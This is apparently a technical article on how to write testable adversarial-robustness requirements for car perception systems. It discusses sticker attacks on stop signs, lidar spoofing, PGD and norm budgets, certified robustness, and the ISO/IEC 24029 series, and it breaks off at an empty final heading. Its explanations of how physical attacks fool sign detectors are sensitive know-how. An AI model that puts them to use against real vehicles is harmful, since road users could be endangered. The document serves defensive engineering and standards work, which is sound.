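# Writing verifiable adversarial robustness requirements for automotive perception

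## Vehicle perception, physical attacks and the parts of a verifiable requirement

Modern cars carry cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In self-driving cars and in functions such as automatic emergency braking, neural networks interpret much of the sensor data to identify signs, lane markings, vehicles and people. The perception component is the part of the vehicle's software that turns sensor data into a description of the road scene.

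Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong output. Later experiments made such changes on the street instead of in image files. A manufacturer that wants protection against these attacks has to give its own engineers or a supplier a written requirement, and someone has to check later whether the product meets it. Much of the difficulty is in wording that requirement.

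### From camera frame to brake

A car driving towards a stop sign at 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres between frames if its camera records 30 frames a second. Light from the sign passes through the windscreen and lens to the image sensor, and a processor then corrects exposure and colour to produce a grid of pixel values.

The detector, a neural network, takes that grid and returns a list. Each entry has a rectangle, a class such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then drops every entry below a cut-off, say 0.5. An attacker who lowers a stop sign's score from 0.9 to 0.4 removes it from the list.

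The tracker links the new detections to those from previous frames. It usually opens a track only after several frames agree, and it keeps a track alive for a while when detections go missing. If it tolerates ten missed frames, an attack has to work continuously for a third of a second, or 4.6 metres of road, before the tracker drops the sign. Sensor fusion combines the camera's tracks with those from radar and lidar. This helps a good deal with a car ahead but much less with a sign, because radar cannot read the sign's printed face. The planner uses the fused description to choose a path and a speed, and the controller turns these into braking and steering.

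*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) assumes a modular chain of this kind (sensing, perception, planning, control). Some manufacturers now train a single network to go from images to a driving path, which leaves fewer points where a tester can take measurements. In a modular system, the result of a test depends heavily on which module the tester measures. For example, an attack that spoils detection in every third frame lowers the detector's score by a third but may not change the braking.

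### Attacks through the scene

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. A common explanation for why small changes can do this, which Pavlitska and colleagues cite, is that a network behaves almost linearly over a very large number of input values. A one-megapixel colour image has three million values, and if each moves slightly in the direction that makes the correct output less likely, the small effects add up. In the laboratory, researchers often change pixel values directly and keep each change under a small fixed limit (a norm-bounded perturbation). This assumes that the attacker can access the data inside the car.

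A physical attack needs no access to the vehicle's computers, because the attacker changes the scene or what the sensor receives. The attacker can fix printed stickers or patches to a sign, a vehicle or the road, often using patterns that a computer has optimised against a detector. The attacker can also project a pattern or an image of an object on to a surface in the camera's view, then switch it off afterwards. The attacker can create false lidar returns by firing laser pulses timed so that the lidar registers points where there is no object.

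Pavlitska and colleagues assess an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the network output an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and the resulting risk as high. These ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements. From the hazard analysis they derive a safety goal: "Ensure robustness of perception models against adversarial manipulation in sensor inputs or the environment."

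### What a test can settle

A requirement is verifiable if some test or inspection of finite cost settles whether a given product meets it, and if two competent testers who work apart would reach the same verdict. Nobody could test the safety goal just quoted. A tester would not know which manipulations to try, how many errors amount to failure, or when to stop looking. That is no fault in a top-level goal, which engineers are supposed to refine, but the refined version has to contain more. Six parts are enough to make it testable:

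1. Function and operating conditions: what the component has to do, and in what light, weather, speed range and kind of road.
2. Attacker's means: what the assumed attacker knows and can do, within limits that a tester can measure, such as sticker area, position, viewing distance or light power. These limits are the threat parameters.
3. Measure: the quantity that the tester computes. A common one is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system still handles correctly under a stated attack.
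4. Threshold: the value of the measure at which the product passes.
5. Test procedure and effort: how the testers produce the attacks, how many runs they make, and how long they keep trying. An attack that nobody finds in an afternoon may turn up within a week, above all if the attacker is adaptive, meaning that he knows the defence and the test and chooses the attack to suit.
6. Exact system version tested: the network's weights, the image processing and the hardware, since a change to any of them can change the result.

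"Perception shall be robust to adversarial attacks" contains none of them. With all six filled in, for one function and one kind of attack, it could become:

> Release 4.2 of the perception component, on the production camera and computer, shall report a stop sign without interruption from 40 metres to 10 metres before it in at least 95 percent of approaches for every sticker layout tested. The requirement applies in daylight and dry weather at up to 50 km/h. The attacker knows the network's weights and may cover up to 10 percent of the sign's face with printed stickers. The testers spend 200 working hours optimising ten layouts and drive 30 approaches with each.

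The figures are invented, but the exact wording matters. Without the phrase "for every sticker layout tested", the 95 percent would apply to all 300 approaches together. Nine harmless layouts would give 270 approaches without a failure, and a tenth that hides the sign on every second approach would add 15 more. The component would then pass with 285 out of 300, exactly 95 percent, even though a real attacker would use the tenth layout.

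Thirty approaches per layout is also a small sample. The rule allows one miss in thirty, so a component with a true success rate of only 90% against a layout would still pass about 18% of the time.

The requirement is now very narrow. It doesn't cover night, projected light, or a sticker that takes up 11 percent of the sign, and a supplier could tune the network to pass it and little else. I don't think this can be avoided. A manufacturer needs a set of such requirements and an argument that together they cover what matters.

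### Why practitioners struggle even without an attacker

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed people who have to write such requirements. Between December 2021 and April 2022, they held seven group interviews with 19 practitioners from five companies, recruited through open calls to the Swedish automotive industry and their own contacts. The participants included product owners, system architects, test and machine-learning engineers, a compliance officer and a system safety engineer.

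Breaking requirements down came up in all seven interviews, and 90 percent of the participants discussed it. One described the traditional method, in which engineers start from a top requirement, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, design an architecture, and allocate a share of the requirement to each component. Participants reported that this works until they reach the learned components, where they get stuck. One said his team would not even start with the traditional method, because requirements could never capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle.

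The interviews give several reasons. An engineer can estimate roughly how accurate the network must be for a given function, but not how precisely people must label the training images to reach that accuracy. Image sharpness is measurable, but its effect on the network's performance is far from linear. One participant warned that a small error in the chain may degrade the whole system completely instead of slightly. Another asked how anyone would define coverage for child pedestrians, whether by their size in the image, their surroundings or the variety of children.

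Thresholds were no easier to set. One participant wondered whether recognising 99 percent of objects is good enough, and whether a detector that finds every object is acceptable if half of its detections are false. Confidentiality kept the interviewees from naming their own targets, so the study does not show what numbers companies use. The sample is also small and mostly reflects one country's industry before 2023.

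Practitioners cope in two main ways. They start with rough requirements and refine them through driving scenarios and road tests, and they use several algorithms and sensors that are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. The published results do not cover deliberate attacks, against which both practices look weaker. An attacker can create a situation that has never occurred on the road, so engineers would not have seen it in road tests. Redundancy helps most when the algorithms fail independently, and an attacker will look for a weakness they share.

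### Performance under stated conditions

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a clearer way to write the first of the six parts in their position paper, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, which has no experiments. They argue that performance and robustness belong in the same requirement. The performance requirement states what the component has to do, and robustness is the set of operating conditions under which it must do this. In their example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position, under all conditions in a referenced table.

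Shahbeigi and colleagues build the table from an earlier catalogue of thirty things that can degrade a car camera, from lens scratches to electromagnetic interference. They leave out those that affect only the frame rate or drop frames, give each remaining factor two or three discrete states, and combine the states within five groups. They then remove impossible combinations. For example, the six factors that arise from using the car have 144 combinations, of which 108 remain. The other groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24, so the table has 252 rows, each of which yields one requirement. Combining states across the groups would give about 80 million rows, and they leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work.

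This turns "robust" into a finite list that a tester can work through, but the list inherits a limit from the operating conditions. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that no description of a car's intended operating conditions can be complete, because anything physically possible can happen on a road, including cyclists on a motorway.

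Some of the states are also defined circularly. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest calling a lens scratch "low" if the perception software can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. A requirement to work with "low" scratches is then met by definition. A tester needs a measure of the scratch that does not depend on the detector, such as the share of the lens it covers.

The same gap is wider for attacks. The table lists "Malicious Attacks" as a factor with the states false and true. A requirement that must hold when the entry is "true" covers both a palm-sized sticker and a powerful projector, and no component could meet it. The requirement would need threat parameters in place of "true". The example requirement also has no threshold. Read literally, it forbids missing even one pedestrian, and it gives no tolerance for "correct position".

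### What the safety standards ask

The main automotive safety standards do not supply the missing numbers for robustness to attack. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing in the car is broken, and names a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among their causes. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats, and its introduction assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. Whether a sticker on a road sign is such an attack is open to interpretation, since ISO 21448 does cover the influence of passive infrastructure. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), deals with machine learning in particular. Pavlitska and colleagues credit it with the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks, including robustness testing. But ISO writes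 in the introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, and expects each project to build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case backed by evidence. In mid-2026 ISO listed both documents as due for revision. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), now in its third edition, likewise asks for a safety case. It covers physical attacks such as damage to a sensor, but not most details of information security. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, states that the standard sets neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk.

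## Pixel budgets and the ISO/IEC 24029 robustness standards

The safety standards for road vehicles set no figure for how much manipulation a network must withstand. Research on adversarial examples has for years used a cap on how far an attacker may change an image's pixel values. With such a cap, a tester can reach a verdict on an ordinary computer, without a car or a road. This kind of cap also appears in ISO/IEC 24029, the series on neural network robustness from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). However, it poorly describes what someone can do to a road sign with stickers, and the series leaves most of the wording of a requirement to its users.

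### Measuring a change to an image

A network receives a colour image as a list of numbers. A crop of 64 by 64 pixels around a sign has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Cameras commonly store each value in 256 steps, and engineers rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, so that one step is 1/255. Write $x$ for the list, $n$ for its length and $\delta$ for the change that the attacker adds, which is also a list of $n$ numbers. A norm turns $\delta$ into a single number, its size. Three norms are in common use:

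$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to $n$. L0 counts how many values changed and ignores by how much. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same, but the name has stuck.)

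The tester then picks a budget, epsilon, and allows every change with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ that keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. For small colour images, a common choice is an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift all 12,288 values, each by at most eight brightness steps, or about 3 percent of the range.

### From a budget to a score

Under that budget, each value can take 17 positions, from eight steps down to eight steps up. That makes about 10^15,120 different images around a single crop, too many to try them all, so the tester has to search. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) established as a standard attack.

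The tester starts from the original crop, or from a random point within the budget. Software computes the loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label $y$. It also computes the gradient, which gives for each of the 12,288 values whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The tester moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has left the budget then goes back to its edge, which is the projection, written $\Pi_\varepsilon$:

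$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. Other values reverse direction, because the best direction for each one depends on how the others have changed. Testers take 20 or 100 steps, often from several random starts. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older, quicker attack that takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

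For a network $f$, an attack $A$ and $N$ test images, robust accuracy is the average of a term that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. Madry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. It classified 87 percent of the unaltered images correctly, 56 percent after FGSM, 50 percent after seven PGD steps and 46 percent after twenty. Two laboratories could therefore correctly reach opposite results on a requirement of "at least 48 percent robust accuracy at 8/255" if one used seven PGD steps and the other used twenty.

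A search that finds nothing also leaves open whether a longer one would have succeeded. Certified robustness settles the question for a given image by proving that

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The idea is easiest to see in a toy network that computes only one weighted sum, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and reports a stop sign when $s$ is above zero. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker's best move is to push every value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by exactly $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If every weight has size 0.01, the score drops by 8/255 × 12,288 × 0.01, or about 3.9. A crop that scores 5 is therefore certified, because no change within the budget can bring its score to zero. A crop that scores 3 is not, and the calculation also gives a change that makes the network miss the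 sign. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by 0.035, which is 111 times less.

Real networks are more complex than a single weighted sum, so verification software usually computes a bound on the worst case. For large networks, this bound is often too loose to prove robustness.

### A sticker in pixel terms

Suppose now that the crop shows a stop sign and the attacker covers 10 percent of it with a sticker, which shifts the values underneath by 0.7. Compare that with the strongest noise that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 admits:

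| Size of the change | Noise of 8/255 on every value | Sticker on 10 percent, shift of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 0.7 |
| L2 | 3.5 | 24.5 |
| L0 | 12,288 values | about 1,229 values |

The largest L2 size possible within the L-infinity budget is 8/255 × √12,288, or about 3.5. The sticker changes each value it covers by 0.7, which is 22 times the L-infinity budget, and its L2 size is 0.7 × √1,229, or about 24.5, which is seven times the maximum. A sticker of this contrast could cover only eight of the crop's 4,096 pixels without exceeding an L2 size of 3.5. On a sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the crop, eight pixels have the area of a square with sides of about 3.3 centimetres.

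In the toy network, the sticker can lower the score by up to 0.7 × 1,229 × 0.01, or 8.6. That is enough to hide the sign in the crop that scored 5, even though the crop has a valid proof of robustness at 8/255.

Nobody could put noise that fits the budget on a sign. The pattern would have to change by at most 3 percent of the brightness range from one 1.2-centimetre square to the next, and the squares would have to line up with the camera's pixels. Dirt or a passing cloud would alter the values by more than the attack does.

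A larger budget does not help. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn the whole crop uniform grey by setting every value to 0.5, so no network can be robust at 0.7. L2 has a similar problem. If a crop's values have a standard deviation of 0.22, which is moderate contrast, the crop is only 0.22 × √12,288 = 24.4 from uniform grey, so an L2 budget large enough to allow the sticker also allows the attacker to erase the sign.

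L0 comes closest, because it permits large changes to a few values. But a budget of 1,229 values also allows 1,229 separate dots scattered across the crop, and it excludes a thin translucent film over the whole sign, which an attacker could easily apply. For this reason, researchers who certify defences against patches mostly consider all images that differ from the original only inside one small region, instead of using norms.

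### What an attacker on the road controls

The pixel budget was never derived from a particular attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised papers on defences for mostly considering "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They examined what would limit the attacker in each situation that such papers cite as motivation. The possible limits range from allowing only changes that a person could not notice, through allowing changes that preserve the content of the image, to allowing any input. A small norm budget corresponds to the strictest of these, and they did not find a convincing case in which a real attacker has to obey it. For example, they note that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

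An attacker on the road doesn't need to be inconspicuous. Drivers pass signs with graffiti, election stickers and rust every day without concern. A pattern that looks like ordinary vandalism is good enough, and even a strange one may stay up for weeks before anyone removes it.

Distance alone changes the pixel budget needed to cover the same attack. A sign that is 32 pixels wide at 40 metres is 64 pixels wide at 20 metres and 128 at 10 metres. The sticker on 10 percent of it changes about 307 values at 40 metres, 1,229 at 20 metres and 4,915 at 10 metres, and its L2 size grows from 12 to 25 to 49. An L0 or L2 budget would therefore need a different figure at each distance, although the sticker is the same and always covers 10 percent of the sign.

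The camera also affects how much a physical change, such as a sticker, alters the pixel values that reach the network. Suppose a black sticker that reflects 5 percent of the light is stuck on white paint that reflects 80 percent, and the camera raises brightness to the power 1/2.2, roughly as a standard tone curve does. If the exposure puts the white paint at 0.8 of full brightness, the sticker shifts the pixel value by 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. At half the exposure, the shift is 0.47. Noise reduction and compression then smooth out fine patterns more than coarse ones.

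A camera recording 30 frames a second captures about 65 images of the sign as the car moves from 40 to 10 metres away at 50 km/h. A norm test on those 65 crops computes a separate change for each, which gives an attacker more freedom than a sticker would, because the sticker is the same object in every frame. However, robust accuracy doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive. At 80 percent robust accuracy, the system misses the sign in 13 of the 65 frames. A tracker that tolerates ten missed frames in a row keeps the sign if the misses are scattered, but drops it if all 13 are consecutive.

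Lidar has no natural pixel norm. A scan is a list of points with coordinates, and the number of points differs from scan to scan, whereas a norm compares two lists of equal length entry by entry. A tester can limit how far each point may move, to 5 centimetres for instance, but that limit doesn't describe an attack in which someone fires laser pulses at the sensor, because the pulses create points that have no counterpart in the original scan.

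*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2020) tested whether networks made robust within a norm budget also resist physical attacks. It evaluated the two most scalable methods, training on PGD examples and randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image. Both had very limited effect against three well-known physical attacks, including stickers on a stop sign. Training against rectangular patches worked much better, so the weakness was more in the choice of threat than in training against attacks.

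### What norm tests are still good for

The practical argument for norm budgets has some merit, because they are quick to test and give repeatable results. An attack on 3,000 crops with 100 steps from each of ten starts takes 3 million gradient computations, or 50 minutes on one machine at a thousandth of a second each. The invented sticker requirement in the background section takes 200 hours of work and 300 approaches by car. Two testers with the same weights, images, software and random starting points will get the same figure, apart from rounding, whereas nobody can guarantee matching results from two afternoons on a test track.

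They are provable as well, because an L-infinity budget describes a box and an L2 budget a ball, and verification software can handle such simple shapes. Nobody has an equally simple description of everything a vandal might print, in every light. The price is that the proofs stop well short of the threat. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the added noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets the vote with probability at least $p$, no L2 change smaller than

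$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9 percent confidence, a tester cannot establish a $p$ above about 0.99993, which gives $R = 3.8\,\sigma$ at best. To certify the sticker of size 24.5, the noise would need a standard deviation of 6.4, more than six times the distance from black to white. No sign would survive that.

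A norm test is useful as a check between releases. If robust accuracy at 8/255 falls from 80 to 50 percent after retraining, the network has become more fragile, and engineers can investigate before starting physical tests with printed stickers. The norm test can't establish whether a component resists stickers, because a component can pass it and still miss a vandalised sign, or fail it because of noise that no attacker outside the car could produce.

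### Part 1: a workflow without figures

Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report, so it gives background and sets no requirements. It defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No product could meet that definition literally, so its usefulness depends on how the user narrows it.

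ISO/IEC 24029 sets out a six-step workflow for testing robustness. The tester states the robustness goals and their metrics, plans the tests, conducts them, analyses the outcome, interprets the results and decides whether the system has met the objective. Planning should produce a written protocol covering the rationale, design, methodology and record-keeping. If the system misses the objective, the tester returns to an earlier step, and the suggested corrections include adding goals and modifying metrics. These corrections are sensible during development, but between a manufacturer and a supplier they create a loophole, because a component that failed may later pass under a different metric.

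The methods fall into three classes. Statistical methods measure performance on a data set and compare the result with a target. Formal methods prove a property over a whole range of inputs. Empirical methods rely on field trials, observation and expert judgement, and ISO/IEC warns that their results are not always reproducible. Running PGD on a fixed set of crops is best classed as a statistical method, and driving past a stickered sign as an empirical one. ISO/IEC expects evaluators to combine the methods because each gives only a partial indication of robustness.

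ISO/IEC's own example shows how hard it is to write a testable goal. ISO/IEC rightly rejects as too vague a goal that only requires a network to cope with inputs unlike its training data. Its improved version keeps this requirement, adds that the inputs come from the same domain and may be physically realisable or hypothetical, and refers to a list of metrics such as root mean square error. It still sets no threshold, and two testers could choose quite different inputs. ISO/IEC says it leaves this open because organisations and situations need different goals and metrics, so evaluation is case-specific.

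The workflow covers attacks in one paragraph, where ISO/IEC calls adversarial examples a sign of "built-in malfunctions" in deep networks and says that known remedies work only to a certain degree. It also says that once testers have detected such a problem, the system can raise a signal when the associated input pattern appears. This may help with accidental patterns, but an adaptive attacker would print a different one.

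### Part 2: what a proof needs

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard for formal methods. The user builds a mathematical model of the system, states the requirement mathematically, and then applies a proof technique. The introduction gives the example of checking whether an image that the network labels "car" keeps that label when the value of an arbitrary pixel changes. This is an L0 budget of one pixel with no limit on the size of the change. For a 64 by 64 crop, there are 69 billion such images. With two pixels there are about 2 × 10^21, which is too many to test individually, so a proof is needed.

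A proof technique can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Users have to write their own rule for inconclusive results into the requirement. If the software proves 700 of 1,000 crops robust, finds counterexamples for 180 and runs out of time on 120, the true share of robust crops is between 70 and 82 percent. With a threshold of 75 percent, the component passes, fails or remains undecided depending on how the contract treats the 120 inconclusive results.

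Part 2 defines its properties over a domain, the set of possible inputs that the user delimits by clearly defined attributes. ISO/IEC distinguishes local properties, which hold around one test image, from global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. Its local example is that a picture of a car keeps its label under every rotation within 5 degrees. Robustness within a norm budget around one crop is also a local property, so a proof of it covers only that crop. Global properties are practical when each input has a meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where a user can bound the inputs by valid ranges. A single pixel value has no meaning on its own, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that meaningful limits are harder to define for such inputs.

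Stability is one of four kinds of property that the user can require over an input domain. It means that the output stays the same throughout the domain, which suits classification, where a stop sign must still be classified as a stop sign under every permitted change. ISO/IEC 24029 lets the user check whether a given domain is stable or search for the largest stable domain, but only the check gives a pass or a fail. The written criterion must define the input domain, the output values and the expected property, which makes this the most precise requirement in the series that is relevant to attacks.

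Sensitivity describes how far the output moves, and it suits networks that estimate a quantity. A requirement for a car might be that the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead changes by less than 2 metres over the domain. The criterion has to include the domain and the thresholds. According to a note in the definition, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the change in input is informative. That looks like a slip, since the rest of the clause treats sensitivity as variation in the output.

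Relevance ranks inputs by their influence on the output, so a user can check, for example, whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels or by the road behind it. ISO/IEC acknowledges that experts can disagree about the result and suggests a vote as one way to settle it. Two testers working independently should reach the same verdict on a requirement, so relevance is a weak basis for one, though it may help an engineer find out why an adversarial sticker fools a network.

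Reachability comes closest to what matters on the road. The user checks whether the system and its surroundings can, over many steps, reach a forbidden state, such as a car crossing the stop line without stopping. ISO/IEC notes that this criterion can express safety properties of the closed loop, not only the relation between one input and one output. It requires a model of the environment, which for a sticker on a sign would have to include how the sign looks to the camera from every distance. The standard's example is again collision avoidance for aircraft, which does not raise this difficulty.

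ISO/IEC writes that the conditions in a robustness specification may change "naturally or adversarially". But a proof covers only the domain that the user specifies. If that domain consists of pixel changes of up to 8/255, even a sound proof covers only faint noise.

### Part 3: thresholds in advance and two sentences on attackers

Part 3 covers statistical methods, so a tester without proof software would use this part. It is still a draft, dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC closed its members' vote on the draft on 28 April 2026 and in June 2026 still listed it as under development, at the end of the enquiry stage. An approval stage may follow before publication, so the wording could still change. Under the notice on the draft's cover, no one may refer to it as an International Standard, which should keep it out of supply contracts for now.

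The draft is firmer on thresholds than its predecessors. It requires the organisation to specify its robustness objectives and metrics at the start, set thresholds, justify them in the documentation, and then measure. For the main methods, the threshold must be set before the assessment, and the system counts as robust if the measured value falls below it. The value may be a drop in performance between normal and disturbed data, a percentage of failed test cases, or an estimated probability of failure. This closes most of the loophole in the Part 1 workflow, but the draft also allows an organisation that sets no threshold at the start to define one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A supplier could thus measure a robust accuracy of 62 percent and then choose a threshold that this result satisfies, all before the formal assessment begins.

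The drop in performance is a misleading measure for a safety function. If the permitted drop is ten percentage points, a detector that falls from 99 to 88 percent fails, while one that falls from 60 to 55 percent passes despite missing far more signs. The rule also compares the measured value with the threshold without adding a margin for a small sample.

The standard requires the tester to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, so that good results in one region cannot hide bad ones in another. Most users would write a weaker requirement for themselves. If the ten sticker layouts in the earlier example had been parts of the domain, the layout that hid the sign on every second approach would have failed on its own. The tester must also evaluate meaningful combinations of disturbances, but the standard does not specify how many are meaningful. That choice could greatly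 change the amount of testing, since the catalogue of camera disturbances by Shahbeigi and colleagues has 80 million possible rows.

ISO/IEC places adversarial robustness inside the intended domain and defines adversarial examples as inputs with "slight perturbations" designed to cause an incorrect response. By that definition, a sticker that changes a tenth of the sign's pixels by 0.7 is hardly an adversarial example. The definition assumes that the attacker keeps the change small, an assumption Gilmer and colleagues questioned.

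The last clause before the bibliography, "Measuring adversarial robustness", has two sentences. According to the first, testers can compute the misclassification rate of the inputs under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". The second lists FGSM, PGD, and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" as methods for producing the perturbation. The last item is odd, since mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a network and is not an established way of making attacks.

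Both sentences use "can", which in ISO's drafting language marks a possibility, while "shall" marks a requirement. A user could therefore ignore the clause and still follow the standard. The clause does not specify a norm, a maximum perturbation, a number of steps or a number of starts. It also treats FGSM and PGD as equal options, although the network of Madry and colleagues was ten percentage points less accurate under the strongest of these tests than under the weakest. Misclassification rate is also the wrong measure for a detector, which under attack typically fails by missing a sign.

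The draft describes methods that estimate the probability of a violation by drawing many samples and using techniques for rare events. These methods suit natural disturbances, but an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. In the toy network, a crop with a score of 3 is 86 standard deviations from failure under random noise, so a sampling test would estimate a failure probability of practically zero, yet a single FGSM step causes a failure. The draft also covers estimates of the smallest harmful perturbation. ISO/IEC recommends using the one it describes to compare models, not as an absolute verdict.

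### The requirement that the series yields

Measured against the six parts of a verifiable requirement, the series supplies method and leaves the content open.

| Part of the requirement | What ISO/IEC 24029 supplies | What the user has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Function and operating conditions | The duty to describe a domain by bounded attributes | The function, distances, light, weather, speeds |
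| Attacker's means | A fixed maximum perturbation, in the draft of Part 3 | The norm and its size, or physical limits in its place, and what the attacker knows |
| Measure | Catalogues of metrics; a misclassification rate for attacks | The choice, and a measure that counts missed objects |
| Threshold | Rules on when to set it and how to justify it | The figure |
| Test procedure and effort | A testing protocol; the names of some attacks | Steps, starts, working time, a rule for inconclusive proofs |
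| Exact system version | Numerical precision as one of the settings to choose; a deployment clause in the draft of Part 3 | Which weights, image processing and computer the verdict applies to |

This openness is partly deliberate, because the series has to serve speech recognition and medical imaging as well as cars, and no single epsilon would suit them all. But it also means that an automotive perception supplier can follow all three parts correctly and deliver a test report about noise of 1/255, which would be useless to a customer worried about vandals.

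Someone who accepts the limits of a pixel budget can still use the ISO/IEC 24029 series to write a complete requirement. The example below uses invented figures and would work as a release check for a network that classifies signs, but it doesn't cover stickers.

1. Function and operating conditions: the sign classifier labels 64 by 64 colour crops of stop signs correctly. The crops come from the production camera in daylight and dry weather, at distances from 10 to 40 metres.
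2. Attacker's means: the attacker knows the network's weights and may change every value of the crop by at most 8/255. He computes a separate change for each crop.
3. Measure: robust accuracy, where a crop counts as correct only if every start of the attack fails to change its label. A second measure is the share of crops with a proof of stability at 1/255.
4. Threshold: at least 80 percent robust accuracy in each of three distance bands of 10 metres, and proofs for at least 60 percent of the crops. The customer sets both figures before the supplier has measured anything.
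5. Test procedure and effort: PGD with 100 steps of 1/255 from ten random starts, on 1,000 crops per band that the supplier has not seen. The verification software gets ten minutes per crop on 100 crops per band, and an inconclusive result counts as no proof.
6. Exact system version tested: the weights file, the code that cuts out and rescales the crops, and the numerical format of the production computer, each with its version number.

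## Stickers on a stop sign: turning an attacker's means into test parameters

An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign is limited by the amount of paper, the printer's range of colours and the few minutes available at the roadside, rather than by a pixel budget. Passing cars then see the stickers from different distances and angles. A tester can measure all of these, but choosing the values is harder, and a much-discussed experiment from 2017 shows how much the results depend on them.

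### Fifteen camera positions and a drive-by

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered a stop sign 76 centimetres across so that a network would classify it as a speed limit sign. In one version they covered the sign with a full-size print that looked like a faded stop sign. In the others they put stickers on it, arranged as graffiti words or as an abstract black and white pattern. They attacked two classifiers, one trained on American signs and one trained on German signs with the stop signs replaced by American ones.

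The researchers photographed the sign from fifteen positions. Five were 5 feet (1.5 metres) away, at angles from head-on to 60 degrees. The other ten were farther away, up to 40 feet (12 metres), with fewer angles as the distance grew. An attack counted as successful in a photograph only if the network classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. The American classifier labelled the sign a 45 mph limit in all fifteen photographs with the poster, all fifteen with the abstract stickers and ten with the graffiti. The German classifier labelled it an 80 km/h limit in twelve of the fifteen with abstract stickers. For the second test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign from 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers worked in 84.8 percent of these frames against the American classifier and 87.5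 percent against the German one.

A safety requirement would count any missed stop sign as a failure. One of the German classifier's three other answers was "Keep Right", so the attack caused a failure in thirteen positions. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every image to the sign by hand. When they let the crop vary at random, the German classifier gave the intended wrong answer in only 60 percent of cases but some wrong answer in all of them. They did not control the light, which ranged from indoor lamps to daylight.

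### The objection and the reply

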